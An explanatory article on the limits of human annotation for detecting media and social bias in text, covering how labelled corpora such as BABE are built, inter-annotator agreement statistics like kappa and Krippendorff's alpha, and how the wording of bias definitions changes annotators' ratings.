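# The limits of human annotation for detecting bias in text

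## What a labelled bias corpus is and how it is made

Bias detection is the use of computers to find slanted or prejudiced writing. The program is usually a classifier, which assigns a text a label such as "biased" or "non-biased". To build one, people called annotators read and label some thousands of sentences or articles, following a guideline made up of a definition, rules and examples. The texts and their labels form a labelled corpus. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its labels resemble the annotators'. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can label a text from a written instruction without this kind of training, but researchers still need human labels to test how well they do it.

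In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) used this method to label 3,700 sentences from US news. At least five annotators read each sentence, and the majority decided its label. Researchers call a merged label like this a gold label and treat it as the correct answer. The best classifier in the study reached a macro F1 score of 0.804 against the gold labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier flags sentences it shouldn't or misses sentences it should flag. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label.

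Researchers normally keep part of the corpus out of training and score the classifier on that part. The score measures only how well the classifier agrees with the gold labels. Suppose the annotators missed every sentence that misled by leaving something out. The classifier would learn to miss them too, and because the held-back part would contain the same mistake, the score would look as good as if the labels were right. A classifier that did flag these sentences would score lower. Random mistakes lower the score because no classifier can predict them, but detecting consistent ones requires something from outside the corpus, such as a second group of annotators with a different guideline.

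### Three things called bias

Media bias is slant in news and, by extension, encyclopedias. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes it as slanting through language, framing or the selection of content. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) divides it into linguistic bias (roughly, word choice), text-level context bias (which includes omission), reporting-level bias (which stories an outlet runs) and cognitive bias (how readers choose and take in the news).

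Social bias is prejudice or stereotyping about groups of people. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, define it as unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race, gender, religion or disability. They count derogatory terms, stereotypes and other abuse aimed at a group. They also count flattering stereotypes, such as the claim that Asians are good at maths. An article can strongly favour one political party without containing any social bias.

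Evans and colleagues treat hate speech as a subset of social bias, much of which is not hateful. "Toxic" is a looser word for rude or abusive language, which can include insults unrelated to any social group, such as an insult to a stranger's cooking.

Much of the evidence on why annotators disagree comes from hateful and toxic speech. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) lists 24 corpora that record information about their annotators. Twelve of them deal wholly or partly with toxic, hateful or offensive language. None has labels for slanted news, though one records how news items make readers feel. The list omits at least one news corpus with data on its annotators' backgrounds, MBIC, which BABE later extended, but the imbalance is still large.

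Some of this evidence from hate speech ought to apply to news as well. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (unclear instructions, the choice of scale) and the annotator (beliefs, identity, fatigue), and all of these are present when someone reads a newspaper. It is much less certain that each effect will be the same size. Whether readers belong to the insulted group directly affects how they react to a slur, whereas a sentence about a tax bill insults no group, even if readers take sides on the bill. When Wessel and colleagues had 354 people rate news articles on a six-point scale, the raters' politics and gender attitudes shifted the ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Hate-speech corpora also consist largely of social media posts, often with an offensive word that annotators can point to, so agreement on them is a poor guide to agreement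 on a long article whose slant lies in what the reporter left out.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Here are two invented sentences about the same event:

- The greedy landlords' lobby rammed the rent bill through the council.
- The council passed the rent bill a month after the landlords' association gave money to four of its members.

The bias in the first sentence is explicit, meaning it is visible in the wording. Deleting "greedy" and "rammed" would remove most of it. Lexical bias is slant that comes from word choice and that rewording could remove.

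The second sentence contains no loaded words and may be entirely true, but it suggests that the landlords bought the vote. Bias conveyed through implication, coded terms, selection or omission is implicit. Here it would also be informational bias, which is slant that comes from which facts a text includes. An annotator who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether it is biased, because that depends on facts outside it, such as who else gave money. The sentence is misleading if the tenants' union gave twice as much to the same four members, but it may be fair reporting if nobody else gave anything.

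Current language models can mistake a surface cue for a bias. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that trigger readers' cognitive biases, all six models marked a sentence that only attributed a factual claim to a public health agency as a trigger for authority bias, the tendency to believe something because an authority vouches for it. They also marked a plain report of a death toll as a trigger for negativity bias. For the three biases with the easiest surface cues, only 9.2% of the passages the models marked matched a passage that annotators had marked for the same bias, compared with 26.9% for the other six biases. These errors were detectable because the annotators had labelled the mechanism of each bias rather than its cue. If they had marked every mention of an expert as authority bias, the models would have scored better.

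Explicit and implicit bias are properties of a text. Psychologists also use "implicit bias" for a person's unconscious attitudes, so calling those "implicit attitudes" avoids confusion. An annotator who distrusts landlords without being aware of it may find the second sentence neutral, and may even miss the bias in the first. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) reviews how annotators' biases get into labels. Bored or distracted annotators pick wrong labels, but Gautam and Srinath worry more about informed, well-meaning annotators who consistently disagree. The task can also distort labels, for instance when the instructions prime annotators for or against something, or when annotators give too much weight to whatever they learn first.

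### From definition to gold label

Any set of labels can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how far the same texts get the same labels from different annotators, or from the same annotators at another time. Researchers often express it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Validity is how far the labels measure the construct, meaning the abstract concept they are supposed to represent, such as political slant. If annotators were asked to flag every sentence containing an exclamation mark, their labels would be almost perfectly reliable but would measure almost nothing about political slant. Because reliability is easier to compute than validity, researchers may be tempted to raise agreement in the easiest way, by asking only about things annotators can point to. Validity is also hard to judge when nobody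 has written the construct down. Wessel and colleagues cite a review of 115 datasets, most of which rely on varying and often unstated definitions of bias.

Making a corpus involves roughly the following steps. BABE, which documents them unusually well, serves as the example.

1. The makers define the construct and write the guideline. Spinde and colleagues chose bias by word choice, which left omission outside the corpus from the start.
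2. They choose the texts and decide how much of each the annotators will see. BABE consists of single sentences, which its makers picked by hand from articles on 12 controversial topics in 14 US outlets, so slant that emerges only over a whole article, or on a quiet topic, had little chance of getting in.
3. They recruit and train annotators. BABE's were master's students with high grades and at least six months' experience with media bias, and whatever such readers tend to overlook, the labels will lack.
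4. The annotators label the texts. In BABE they first marked the words that induced bias and then judged the whole sentence, an order that may have drawn their attention to words.
5. The makers check the labels and revise the guideline. BABE's annotators had to give reasons for their decisions in group discussions and the makers kept only labels that the annotators could explain, which works against a slant that a reader senses but can't pin down.
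6. The makers combine the labels into a gold label, in BABE by majority vote, and what the outvoted annotators saw drops out of it.

Most of these choices have a decent reason. Spinde and colleagues used single sentences because, they argue, bias by word choice rarely depends on anything outside the sentence. That is plausible for "greedy". But together the choices narrow the question, and the label "biased" ends up meaning only that most of a small group of trained readers could point to loaded wording in an isolated sentence.

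### Looking for the biased word in Wikipedia

In an early study, *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) took their gold labels from the edit histories of Wikipedia, which requires a neutral point of view and keeps every past version of every page. They collected 7,464 articles that were or had been in dispute over neutrality and searched their histories for short edits whose accompanying comment mentioned the neutrality policy. In 2,235 sentences the editor had replaced or deleted exactly one word, and that word became the gold label. The researchers then tested whether ordinary readers would choose the same words.

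In a sample of 100 edits, 57 concerned framing bias, the use of openly subjective or one-sided words, such as "McMansions" instead of "homes". The other 43 concerned epistemological bias, in which a word presupposes that a statement is true or casts doubt on it. For example, one edit changed "Kuypers claimed" to "Kuypers stated". This bias is lexical because changing the verb removes it, but "claimed" only implies doubt, so lexical bias is not always explicit.

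The authors then gave 230 of the sentences to crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples. They already knew that every sentence was biased and only had to type in the one word that made it so. Ten workers answered for each sentence, and the authors excluded those who failed a short comprehension question.

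Even so, just 30% of the workers' answers matched the word the editor had changed. Ranking the words in each sentence by number of votes helped a little. The table shows the share of sentences in which the editor's word ranked first, or in the top three, for the workers, the paper's classifier and two simpler methods.

| Method | First choice | Among first three |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 2.18% | 9.13% |
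| Wikipedia's list of words to avoid | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Classifier | 34.35% | 58.70% |
| Crowd workers, by votes | 37.39% | 59.13% |

Recasens and colleagues conclude that bias in reference works is subtle enough for people to miss, and the workers did have most trouble with terms that are one-sided only within a particular topic. But two workers named the same word 40.73% of the time, against 5.1% by chance, and they agreed with each other more often than with the editor. In the sentence "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", the crowd and the classifier both chose "eschew", while the editor had replaced "orthodox". It is hard to call "eschew" simply wrong, and Recasens and colleagues describe such errors by their classifier as acceptable. The gold label records what one editor decided to fix, so it is only indirect evidence of where the bias lies. Because the study kept only one-word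 edits, it also left out any bias that takes more than a changed word to repair.

The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, a later and larger collection, pairs passages that Wikipedia editors objected to with the editors' rewrites. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested three language models on it, and the best of them told biased from neutral versions with 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Those models are long out of date, but a second result from the study has aged less. Crowd workers compared rewrites by GPT-4 with rewrites by Wikipedia's editors, without knowing which was which, and 70% rated the model's as more neutral. The researchers thought that the model sometimes applied the neutrality policy more thoroughly than the editor had, but the extra changes count against it when its rewrite is compared with the editor's.

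Labels of this kind are now used in Tone Check, a Wikipedia feature. According to the *Tone Check* page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikipedia developers' public task tracker, the feature prompts newcomers to revise text when a classifier detects a tone that experienced volunteers would agree is not neutral. A trial began on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. For the English training and evaluation data, according to the same page, the developers looked for edits that other users had undone citing the guideline on puffery, and for sentences that editors had tagged as promotional. To test the classifier, they also needed examples of acceptable writing, which for several languages they took from experienced users' edits to the same articles. A slant that experienced editors share would therefore count as neutral.

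## Measuring agreement between annotators

An edit on Wikipedia records one editor's judgement and doesn't show whether a second editor would have changed the same word. When several annotators label the same texts independently, researchers can measure how much the labels depend on who gave them. Dozens of formulas exist for this, but papers on bias mostly use percentage agreement, one of two statistics called kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha.

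### From percentage agreement to alpha

Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences as biased or unbiased and give the same label to 80 of them. Their percentage agreement is 80%, but some of those matches would have happened by chance. Two people choosing labels by coin toss would agree on about half the sentences. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, shows that chance agreement is higher when one label is very common. If both annotators assign labels at random, using "unbiased" 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of the sentences on average.

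Both kappas correct for this in the same way:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement differ in how they define chance. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 sentences and each marks 50 as biased, they would be expected to agree half the time by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If one instead marks 60 and the other 40, still with 80 matches, expected agreement drops to 0.48 and kappa rises to 0.62, although the two now differ in how readily they see bias. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason. Artstein and Poesio find the behaviour less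 strange, because they consider a label more trustworthy when a lenient and a strict judge agree on it than when two like-minded judges do. But they too prefer a measure that pools everyone's labels for testing whether other annotators would produce the same ones.

Fleiss's kappa pools the annotators' label frequencies to estimate chance agreement, and it works for any number of annotators because it counts agreeing pairs. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split three to two over a sentence, only four of the pairs agree, so the sentence's agreement score is 0.4. A majority vote would still give that sentence a gold label that looks as certain as any other. Many papers write "kappa" for both Cohen's and Fleiss's statistics, so readers may need to check which one a paper uses.

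Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For our two annotators, the observed disagreement is 0.20. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random from all 200, regardless of which sentences they came from. If both annotators said "biased" for 40 sentences and both said "unbiased" for another 40, there are 100 labels of each kind. After the first draw, 100 of the remaining 199 labels differ from the one drawn, so the expected disagreement is 100/199, or about 0.503. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.503, or about 0.60.

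If only 5 of the 80 matches are on "biased" and 75 are on "unbiased", alpha falls to about 0.22. Each of the 20 disputed sentences adds one label of each kind, so the 200 labels include 30 "biased" and 170 "unbiased". The probability that two labels drawn at random differ is then 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199) = 0.256, which gives the lower alpha.

| | Balanced labels | Skewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "biased" | 40 | 5 |
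| Both say "unbiased" | 40 | 75 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.503 | 0.256 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The drop makes sense if you look only at the sentences that at least one annotator marked as biased. With the disputed sentences split evenly, each annotator in the skewed case marked 15 sentences, and the other also marked only 5 of them. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a smaller example of the same calculation, in which two observers agree on six items out of ten and alpha is 0.095.

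Alpha can also be calculated with missing labels and for rating scales, where it can count larger differences between ratings as larger disagreements. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five observers who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were between adjacent points. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation accounted for the order of the points, and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same. A paper that reports alpha for a bias scale therefore needs to state which version it used.

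### When one answer is rare

For *Social Bias Frames* (2019), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues built a corpus of 44,671 social media posts, many from offensive joke forums and hate sites. Three crowd workers per post answered questions about what it implied and about whom. The workers agreed 82.4% of the time on average, with an average alpha of 0.45, but agreement varied widely between questions.

| Question about the post | Share of "yes" | Agreement | Alpha |
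|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the author mean to offend? | 43.4% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does it target a group? | 50.9% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Is it lewd? | 7.9% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Does the author belong to the targeted group? | 4.6% | 94% | 0.17 |

Workers agreed 94% of the time both on lewdness and on whether the author belonged to the targeted group, yet alpha was 0.62 for lewdness and only 0.17 for group membership. Sap and colleagues blame the rarity of "yes" answers as well as the difficulty of the judgement. With so few of them, two answers drawn at random would match about nine times in ten, so 94% is not much of an achievement. (The rounded percentages would by themselves give an alpha of about 0.3, so the figures may not all rest on the same set of answers.)

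Some researchers think that alpha and kappa are too low when one label is much more common than the others, and use coefficients that depend less on how common each label is. This choice can change the conclusion about how well annotators agree. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a yes/no question to which annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. Their answers score 0.41 on Fleiss's kappa and 0.85 on Gwet's AC1, one of the alternatives. Artstein and Poesio defend the low scores. When one label is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator confirms, and an annotator who can't identify the rare cases can still agree with a colleague on nearly everything else. The low scores seem right for bias detection, because a classifier that has learned only to recognise unbiased sentences is useless.

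A low alpha on a small, lopsided sample is also unstable. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), untrained coders labelled texts from a series of earlier studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 although the coders agreed more than 85% of the time. The paper warns that with 100 texts, a single changed label can shift alpha a lot. In the skewed example above, if one annotator relabels a disputed sentence as biased, so that both annotators agree, alpha rises from 0.22 to 0.28. The same change in the balanced example raises it only from 0.60 to 0.62.

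### How much agreement is enough

The usual minimum acceptable alpha is 0.667. Artstein and Poesio trace it to a 1980 textbook in which Krippendorff suggested, very cautiously, that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions and that only higher values count as good. Computational linguists adopted the rule in the 1990s. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a scale on which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" agreement. The average of 0.45 in *Social Bias Frames* is therefore moderate on the medical scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* that no available news-bias dataset came near 0.667.

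One reason to doubt the floor is that it comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research that draws conclusions directly from the labels. People who build a bias corpus usually want to train a classifier, and agreement is a poor guide to how well a classifier will learn. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which classifiers learned well from very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern, but had trouble with much more reproducible labels if the disagreements followed one. Artstein and Poesio still consider reliability relevant, because a classifier can learn a meaningless regularity.

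Alpha measures the reliability of individual labels, but most corpora use several labels per text. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, individual annotators' grades had an alpha of 0.57, below the minimum, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.80. Averaging reduces random errors, but not a misreading that all the annotators share.

The most basic objection is that some judgements may have no single right answer. Barbara Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, questions a notion of reliability that assumes labels follow a given standard, since more than one label for a text can be plausible. If readers with different views of the police honestly disagree about a report on a protest, forcing their agreement up to 0.667 would falsify the result. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs for subjective tasks with benchmarks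 based on replication, which compare a score with those others get when they repeat the task.

Many researchers already ignore the minimum threshold for alpha. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for judgements of which of two answers people preferred, and accepts it as normal for a subjective task. That may be fair, but a badly written guideline could also produce an alpha that low, even if the task is subjective.

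Corpus makers should compare their chosen minimum for agreement with a confidence interval rather than a single value. The alpha of 0.76 for the election articles had a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.8 and about 1% that it was below 0.7.

### Where disagreement comes from

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, listed reasons why annotators disagree and applied the list by hand to part of a Twitter dataset on offensive language. Xu and Jurgens summarise these reasons as sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common in that dataset. Xu and Jurgens separate random variation from systematic variation because a model can learn only from the systematic kind.

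The timing of labels can sometimes reveal carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Two of them gradually fell into patterns that looked like inattentive labelling. Kappa was 0.98 when annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. The higher figure is hard to interpret, because people who work at the same moment may have the same instructions fresh in mind, but one would also expect 0.98 if they were talking to each other.

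For the other sources, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give useful examples:

- The text may be ambiguous. Someone who writes that they will take a "bitch" out may be threatening a woman or walking a dog.
- Context may be missing. Whether a slur is hateful can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group it names. The invented sentence about the landlords' donations had the same problem.
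- The task may be unclear. In "Berlin decided", the name could count as a place or as a government, and annotators will differ if the guideline doesn't say which.
- The annotators' values may differ. Everybody understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree on whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

These categories overlap more than they appear to in the list. A guideline on whether age groups count would settle the last example, so an unclear task explains it just as well as differing values do. Khurana and colleagues treat missing context as a cause of ambiguity, while Sandri and colleagues list it separately.

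Alpha does not show why annotators disagree, because the formula uses only the number of times each pair of labels occurs. In the balanced example, which had an alpha of 0.60, the 20 disputed sentences might all come from the end of a long session, when one annotator was tired. Or they might all quote only the police, which one annotator considers slanted and the other considers normal reporting. The sentences need to be labelled again in the first case, but in the second that would not help, and the researchers have to decide whether their definition of bias includes one-sided quotation. Artstein, in a chapter on inter-annotator agreement, warns that a global coefficient can mask such differences and recommends looking for patterns in the disagreements. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, found that low agreement on texts in offensive-language data did not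 necessarily reflect poor annotation.

A high alpha also needs explaining, because two observers can share a prejudice and be wrong together, as Artstein and Poesio point out. They also list practices that raise agreement without making the labels easier to reproduce, such as letting annotators discuss their decisions or employing close collaborators who already know what the project is looking for. Discussions like those BABE's annotators held may improve the labels, but testing how well the written guideline works requires labels given independently, before any discussion.

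### Asking the same annotator twice

Giving annotators the same texts again, after they have had time to forget their answers, can help explain disagreement, but researchers rarely do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how far annotators agreed with themselves.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) measured how often annotators repeat their own labels for hate speech. They asked German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 short texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not, and to repeat the task two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with a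 kappa of 0.49. They were no less consistent when a text appeared in the other language the second time. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of their labels. The least consistent repeated only 20%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that this person had changed their understanding of the task.

Different annotators in the study agreed with each other 64.2% of the time, so two people disagreed on about 36% of the texts. Individual annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers on about 25%. If each person's second answer was independent of the first, only the remaining ten percentage points or so reflect lasting differences between people. The study is small, but it suggests that not every disagreement is a difference in perspective. The majority label was more stable than individual annotators' labels and stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts.

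*Consistency is Key* found almost the same rate in an experiment where 16 crowd workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The workers repeated 74.2% of their labels overall and 74.4% of those for offensive language. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so people may well be more consistent on ordinary ones.

Self-agreement might help to separate the causes of disagreement. If annotators disagree with each other but each sticks to their own answer, the text is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult. To test this idea, two researchers read the texts and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not match the pattern of agreement, and they barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive-language texts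 and 0.02 for one of the other tasks. The idea remains plausible but unconfirmed, and even specialists apparently can't tell by reading a text why people disagree about it.

Even experts can label the same text inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert assigned narrative functions to passages of Sumerian myths several times over some months, and agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. However, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite closely supervised experts who labelled abusive language with a self-agreement of 0.89, so a narrower task and more supervision may make labels much more consistent.

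### Agreement gained by asking for less

Corpus makers whose alpha is too low can improve the guideline, train the annotators better, or ask an easier question. In an invented example, two annotators label 100 sentences, of which 20 contain loaded words, 20 use neutral words but are slanted by the selection of facts, and 60 are neutral. The annotators first use a broad definition that covers both kinds of slant, then one that covers only loaded words.

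| Definition | Marked as biased by | Loaded words | Slanted by selection | Neutral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | both | 16 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| | one | 3 | 9 | 10 | 22 |
| | neither | 1 | 4 | 50 | 55 |
| Loaded words only | both | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| | one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | neither | 0 | 19 | 59 | 78 |

Under the broad definition, the observed disagreement is 0.22. Of the 200 pooled labels, 68 are "biased" and 132 are "unbiased", so the expected disagreement is 0.451 and alpha is about 0.51, well below the minimum. Under the narrow definition, the observed disagreement is 0.04, the expected disagreement is 0.322, and alpha is about 0.88, which meets even Krippendorff's stricter standard.

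But under the narrow definition, none of the 20 sentences slanted by selection is marked as biased by both annotators. Under the broad definition, both caught 7 of them, and at least one caught 16. With the narrow definition, 19 of the 20 go into the corpus as examples of unbiased writing, and a classifier trained on it would learn to label such sentences unbiased. A user could not tell this from the alpha of 0.88.

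Throwing out disputed sentences has a similar effect. If the makers keep the broad definition and delete the 22 sentences on which the annotators differed, alpha on the rest is a perfect 1, but the deletion removes 9 of the 20 sentences slanted by selection, compared with 3 of the 20 with loaded words. Leonardelli and colleagues found that selecting training and test texts by annotator agreement strongly affected how well classifiers performed, and they argue for including more ambiguous cases in future datasets.

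Merging categories can raise agreement too. In one study that Artstein and Poesio describe, kappa for annotators deciding which sense of a noun was being used rose from about 0.45 to 0.86 after the researcher merged similar senses. *Social Bias Frames* adjusted the number of possible answers to its questions after pilot studies showed where annotators disagreed. Such changes are legitimate. Artstein and Poesio see a trade-off between how complex a judgement is and how reliably people can make it, and they want labelling schemes that are sophisticated enough to be useful and reliable enough to repeat.

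A narrow definition of bias is honest if the label is "loaded wording", but misleading if the label is "biased" and users take the high alpha as evidence that the annotators could recognise bias in general. Dataset makers who want to cover slant in both wording and selection can ask about each separately and publish an alpha for each, even if the one for selection is low. Sap and colleagues published an alpha for each of their questions, which showed that the average of 0.45 included a score of 0.17.

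## Choosing and writing the definition of bias

The invented example compared two definitions on the same sentences. Makers of real corpora seldom see such a comparison, because they usually label their texts under only one definition. Comparing their corpus with someone else's may not help either, since the same name can mean different things in two corpora.

### One name for different biases

Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing MBIB*, reviewed 322 publications on media bias and listed the 115 datasets they used. They warn that definitions in this field overlap and are often unclear, so researchers can end up studying different biases under the same name. Some researchers treat "linguistic bias" as an objective property of the language, some as a largely subjective matter of word choice, and others use the term for wording that conveys stereotypes. Definitions of hate speech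 differ on whether offensive language is enough to qualify. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech still diverge, and datasets inherit the differences through their guidelines.

Sometimes the labelling method takes the place of a definition. In 20 of the 115 datasets, each article gets the bias rating of the outlet that published it. "Biased" then means that someone rated the outlet as partisan, so even a weather report from that outlet is labelled biased.

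The review combines 22 of the datasets into a benchmark and reduces every label to "biased" or "unbiased". For political bias, "left" and "right" both become "biased". The benchmark's task for text-level context bias, which includes omission, has 28,329 texts, but 26,235 come from a collection of Reddit posts and comments labelled for abuse, and only 2,094 are sentences from news articles. A classifier could score well on this task by recognising abuse, without ever detecting an omission. The review acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't cover informational bias. The benchmark also has no task for reporting-level bias, because five of the six datasets found for it weren't publicly available and the sixth had no labels.

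### Three definitions for the same articles

These datasets also differ in their texts and annotators, so comparing them doesn't show how much the definition itself matters. Wessel and colleagues kept both constant in a 2026 experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They chose 300 English-language news articles from 39 outlets across the political spectrum and recruited 354 US crowd workers through Prolific. Each participant read six articles and rated each one for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, which produced 8,496 ratings.

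For every category, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different concepts from earlier research. Each participant saw only one of the three, since people who can compare definitions might respond to the contrast between them. The definitions of linguistic bias described three different things:

- Loaded word choice, as when an article reports that police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd".
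- Grammar that hides who is responsible, as when an article mentions a cut in disability benefits without naming the minister who made it.
- Demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies" for people with an opioid addiction.

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "In my opinion, this article contains linguistic bias" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The ratings averaged 3.77 under the definition about word choice, 3.40 under the one about grammar and 2.97 under the one about labels. The articles were the same, but since the middle of the scale is 3.5, participants on average leaned slightly towards finding linguistic bias under the first definition and against it under the other two. This order is plausible because loaded words are presumably more common in the news than labels like "junkies".

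The choice of concept mattered less in the other categories. Gender bias averaged 2.33 when it meant that one gender appears more often as experts or main actors, 2.02 when it meant stereotyped traits, and 2.03 when it meant irrelevant attention to looks or family. The differences for political and context bias were statistically detectable but small.

| Category | The three concepts | Largest difference between averages | Alpha within one definition |
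|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides responsibility; demeaning labels | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Visibility; stereotyped traits; irrelevant personal focus | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Political | Praise and blame; choice of issues; interpretation of events | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Context | Omitted facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.21 | 0.18 |

(The first two differences follow from the averages above. Elsewhere the paper gives them as 0.84 and 0.34.)

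Each definition also came in a short and a long version. The long version explained the concept in more detail and gave three examples instead of one. The longer version raised the average for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 but made no detectable difference in the other three categories.

The concept accounts for only 4.4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and 1.1% or less in the other categories, though Wessel and colleagues call it a primary driver of divergence between annotators. It matters more than length or the participants' politics. Much of the remaining variation is disagreement between readers. In the 15% of combinations of article, category and definition that two to four people rated, two people's ratings differed by 1.36 points on average. The definition therefore shifts the average over many articles, as Wessel and colleagues stress, but doesn't produce a stable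 label for any particular article. A shift in the average can still change many of the labels in a corpus if its makers cut the scale in the middle to get yes-or-no labels.

Participants given the same definition agreed far more about political bias than about any other type, and ratings of political bias also differed least between definitions. Wessel and colleagues infer that people share a fairly stable idea of what political bias is. Context bias needs another explanation, because its ratings also hardly changed with the definition, but alpha was only 0.18. Participants reopened the definition of context bias about as often as the one for linguistic bias, and three times as often as those for gender and political bias, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Perhaps they couldn't apply it, since readers who see only the article often can't tell what it omits and may fall back on a general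 impression of slant.

The alpha for gender bias may be low partly because participants rarely saw this bias, which had an average rating of just 2.12. The alpha for all categories together, 0.39, probably overstates agreement, because it also counts participants' agreement that gender bias was rarer than context bias.

Participants also stated how confident they were in each rating. Confidence differed between concepts but not between short and long definitions. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings (correlations of 0.42 to 0.45), but Wessel and colleagues report that they didn't agree with each other more closely. Giving more weight to confident annotators when building a corpus would therefore favour extreme ratings, with no reason to think those ratings more reliable.

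For every category except context bias, articles with average ratings between 3 and 4 were the most sensitive to the choice of definition. This is partly because an article can't average close to 1 if its ratings vary widely. Still, borderline articles are the ones people need a definition for.

The study was limited to US crowd workers. Each of them rated an article only once, so some of the 1.36 points may come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Reading time fell from 176 seconds for the first article to 103.5 for the sixth, although the ratings didn't drift. The researchers made the concepts and their examples as different from each other as they could defend. Two corpora with more similar definitions may therefore differ less, while other concepts in use could differ more. Because each concept came with its own examples, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.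 In nearly every category, the choice of concept affected the ratings of four language models even more than it affected people's ratings of the same articles.

### Definitions that leave the hard cases open

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether annotators given a definition agree more than annotators without one, using German tweets about refugees. The six researchers had first labelled 541 tweets themselves, two people per tweet. Although they knew the definitions in the literature, their alpha was only 0.38.

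They then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users. The participants decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own understanding. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

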